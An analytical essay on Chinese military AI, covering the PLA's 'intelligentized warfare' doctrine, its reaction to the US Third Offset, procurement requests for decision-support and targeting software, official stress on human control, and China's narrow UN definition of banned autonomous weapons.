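The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, took the American victory over Iraq in 1991 as its standard for modern war. According to *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016), the PLA aimed to finish mechanizing and "informatizing" its forces by 2020, which meant equipping them with machines and linking them through computer networks. As a shortcut, from the 1990s it also developed "trump card" weapons to strike weak points in American battle networks. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an early CNAS study of Chinese military AI, quotes President Jiang Zemin describing them as the weapons "the enemy is most fearful of". These weapons were a kind of offset, since China was using missiles against a navy it could not yet match.

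When the Pentagon announced its innovation programme in November 2014, China was still acquiring Second Offset technologies, including stealth aircraft and its own navigation satellites. Two air force professors, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, doubted that the United States could keep a lead when technology spreads so easily, an objection Hasik also raised. *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* reports that other analysts called the strategy a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to cover American weaknesses.

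In spring 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania describes high-level PLA seminars on the match and a commentary that likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that October President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up "military intelligentization".

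Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's name for the stage after informatized warfare, in which AI is to be as important as computer networks are now. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) dates its arrival in doctrine to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University. But *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon 2021) found that the PLA had not adopted a definition of the term. *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later found that the PLA still had not released official guidance on it. The term's vagueness can be useful to the PLA's services, which Kania expected to use it when competing for money.

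### How much was due to the Third Offset

The best evidence that American strategy drove the change comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. Apart from one article in 1988, Chinese authors showed minimal interest in military AI until 2015, then wrote about it increasingly often. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. One author, an engineer at a state defence company, wrote that the Americans had released the Third Offset to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

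AlphaGo's victory came little more than a year after the Third Offset, so the study's yearly count of articles cannot separate their effects, and the most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo. The study also included only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, so it may have missed earlier work on automatic or uncrewed weapons that used other words. If so, part of the surge after 2015 was a change of vocabulary.

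Chinese authors may also have cited the United States to win support for projects they already wanted, as some Soviet officers probably did in the 1980s. In the 1988 article, published 26 years before the Third Offset, Qian Xiaojiang pointed to rapid American progress in decision-support software and urged China to "have some sense of urgency".

Chinese work on these technologies is also older than the American strategy. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania traces some of it to a state research plan that supported AI from the late 1980s. China also bought Israel's anti-radar Harpy drone in the 1990s. Kania writes that American initiatives "intensified" China's efforts, which seems about right. The Third Offset probably sped up the work and supplied some of its ideas, such as teams of people and machines, but China would very likely have automated without it.

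Some analysts have pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan resembles one the White House published in October 2016, including in some of its recommendations. The resemblance is good evidence of imitation, but the White House plan was a national research strategy, not part of the Third Offset.

The United States was also responding to China, so each government could truthfully say that it was reacting to the other. The United States began the Third Offset partly because of Chinese missiles, which China had developed partly because of American precision weapons. It later started Replicator in response to the number of weapons China had.

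### Attacking the enemy's networks

Chinese doctrine aims more to paralyse an enemy than to destroy its forces one by one. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes two connected ideas. "System destruction warfare" means striking the sensors, communications and command posts that hold a force together. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to help find the weak points in that system and then striking them.

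If an enemy's 40 missile launchers depend on two radars and two command posts, an attacker may be able to disable the whole force with four strikes instead of 40. People can easily approve four attacks, but it is hard to work out beforehand which four sites matter and to find them again if they move. This kind of warfare therefore creates more demand for decision-support software than for weapons that choose their own targets.

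The PLA's purchasing requests fit that pattern. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 public AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and examined those that concerned command, surveillance and targeting. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA wanted software that could combine data from several sensors and follow ships, recognize submarines by their sound and calculate the orbits of satellites. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Software would have to fly that many aircraft, but a commander could still approve each attack.

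Some requests came closer to having machines select targets, such as those for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. Even in those cases, a person may already have chosen the target, as with many homing missiles.

Chinese researchers are building military language models on DeepSeek's commercial ones. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes models that process many kinds of intelligence and produce recommendations and early warnings for commanders.

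The requests show what the PLA wanted but not what it received or put into service. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their report cannot show whether the PLA is buying weapons that select targets.

### What Chinese officers say about control

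Some Chinese military thinkers have predicted that combat will become too fast for human minds to follow, a prediction that gives Kania's study its title. Commanders would then supervise machines without taking part in each decision. Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the United States to take people out of the loop, but did not expect full autonomy soon, because the PLA prefers to keep control at the top.

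Official writing since then has stressed human control. The political scientist Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share of these that insisted on human authority rose only slightly, from about 5 to 6 percent.

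The newspaper mainly argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war. It also accepts that commanders may delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as the commanders can intervene, so a supervised weapon that selects its own targets could still satisfy the principle. Lim cautions that the articles show the PLA's authorized position, not what officers privately believe.

Chinese authors also worry about reliability. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", though few of the 140 articles covered in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* share their caution. Lim found warnings in the *PLA Daily* that software trained on unrepresentative data might direct fire at secondary targets. Another concern was "high score, low ability", meaning software that does well in tests but badly in use.

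### The Party and its officers

Robert Work predicted that authoritarian states would delegate more to machines because they distrust their own people. China does distrust its officers. In January 2026 the government put two of its most experienced generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) summarizes the official explanations, which included corruption and endangering the Party's absolute control over the military. Five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 no longer serve on it.

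Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA values decision-support software partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. But such software only advises officers, and the Party has reasons to fear weapons that act alone. Kania points out that commanders who are reluctant to delegate to subordinates may be just as reluctant to delegate to machines. A small example of why Party leaders might worry came in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party.

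The alternative is to trust junior officers more. RAND (2026) analysed Chinese military writings and found that some PLA researchers favour mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. Mission command conflicts with the leadership's preference for central political control. The Soviet army faced a similar choice in the 1980s.

Lim adds that the purges could damage the software meant to make up for weak officers. An officer who has seen superiors disappear may exaggerate a unit's readiness, and software that relies on such reports will overestimate readiness too. This is a serious problem for software that plans operations, but much less so for targeting software, which is trained mainly on camera, radar and sonar data. Political pressure may therefore affect China's decisions about when to fight more than its software's ability to recognize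 a ship.

### What China has displayed

At a parade in September 2025, China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The Zhuhai air show opens on 7 December 2026, and *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the maker of the CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones will bring full-scale aircraft. Defense News (2026) describes the show as a display of strength to Chinese and foreign audiences and a way to win exports, so exhibitors have reason to make their products sound advanced.

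| System | Public evidence | Who or what selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy drone | Searches for radars after launch | The drone, within an area a person chose |
| Drone swarms | A state company flew 200 fixed-wing drones together in 2018 | Unknown |
| TYW-1 drone | Takes off and lands by itself; reportedly needs little human help to track and attack | Unclear |
| CH-7 and CH-9 drones | Makers' descriptions and displays | Unknown |
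| Jinghai boat | Reportedly navigates by itself | Nobody, as it appears to be a sensing vessel |
| Hongshan command software | Maker says it coordinates drones, ground vehicles and boats | Unclear |

Outsiders know the behaviour of the oldest weapon in the table best, and have very little comparable evidence about the newer Chinese systems. Ukrainian specialists learned how Russia's V2U worked by taking captured ones apart, but nobody has been able to do this with a Chinese swarm.

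To fly in formation, 200 drones need to keep their distance from one another, but they don't need to recognize an enemy. An exhibit in Beijing's military museum depicts a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, but this is evidence only of an ambition. Kania warns in the Hoover essay that observers can't tell how autonomous a swarm is from its size or appearance.

Hongshan, a Chinese autonomous mission management system, may matter more than any single drone. Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the 2024 version demonstrated coordinated swarm flights and that the new version can connect different kinds of uncrewed vehicle and use AI to complete several tasks. The maker says it supports "closed-loop operations", which begin with combining reconnaissance data. The phrase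 could mean that the software carries out an attack from start to finish by itself, or only that it passes information back and forth while a person approves each step.

The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities for intelligentized warfare and is studying the war in Ukraine for useful practices, according to California Insider's summary, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

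### A narrow ban

In April 2018 China told the United Nations talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper for the talks listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant:

1. They carry enough force to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
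4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Together, these criteria describe a weapon that hardly any military would want. Harpy would remain legal because it attacks only radars and does not learn, even though it selects its own target. A drone that searched the Taiwan Strait for warships would also remain legal if someone could call it back. In a 2022 paper, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined in much the same way, from "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time.

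The PLA's own dictionary has a much broader definition. According to Kania, it describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition covers most of the weapons campaigners want to restrict, and China's diplomats could have proposed something like it.

China may have chosen the narrow definition because it thought other powers might accept it, or because it wanted credit for supporting a ban without giving anything up. The second explanation seems more likely, since the ban would not cover any weapon China is known to have. Kania notes that the PLA has often treated international law as a tool of "legal warfare" rather than a limit on itself. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* calls China's repeated requests for regulation a progressive step, but questions how far China's actions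 will match them.

### The larger side that feels weaker

China is ahead in ships and missiles in the western Pacific and continues to build both. The Pentagon's December 2025 report says it also plans six more aircraft carriers by 2035, according to a policy brief by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Being outnumbered is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for China's interest in automating targeting. Rivalry fits better, as does the availability of good technology, since China has leading AI companies and dominates the market for small drones.

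A defender of the argument could reply that China does not consider itself the stronger side. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. In 2017 Kania thought the PLA saw itself as close to overtaking the United States in AI, but the 140 articles are mostly about catching up, and one calls Chinese progress in military AI "relatively lagging behind". Inexperience can also favour machines. The Hoover essay suggests China's navy might adopt uncrewed carrier aircraft sooner because it has little experience with piloted ones.

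The purchasing requests give this reply some support. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology to find submarines and track satellites, two areas where the PLA worries about American advantages. If China automates most where it feels weakest, some kind of inferiority is probably part of the reason.

However, the reply changes the original claim from "a smaller force automates to make up for its numbers" to "a military automates wherever it feels behind." Almost every military feels behind in something, so the new claim is hard to prove wrong. One way to test it would be to compare China's spending on automation where it leads with its spending where it lags. The purchasing study cannot provide this comparison, because many requests were too vague or too mixed to count by task.

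China is also automating where it already leads, in numbers. Deng (2026), in *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the exhibits at Zhuhai include two low-cost drones designed for mass production. Hicks had wanted cheap drones so that the United States could match China's numbers.
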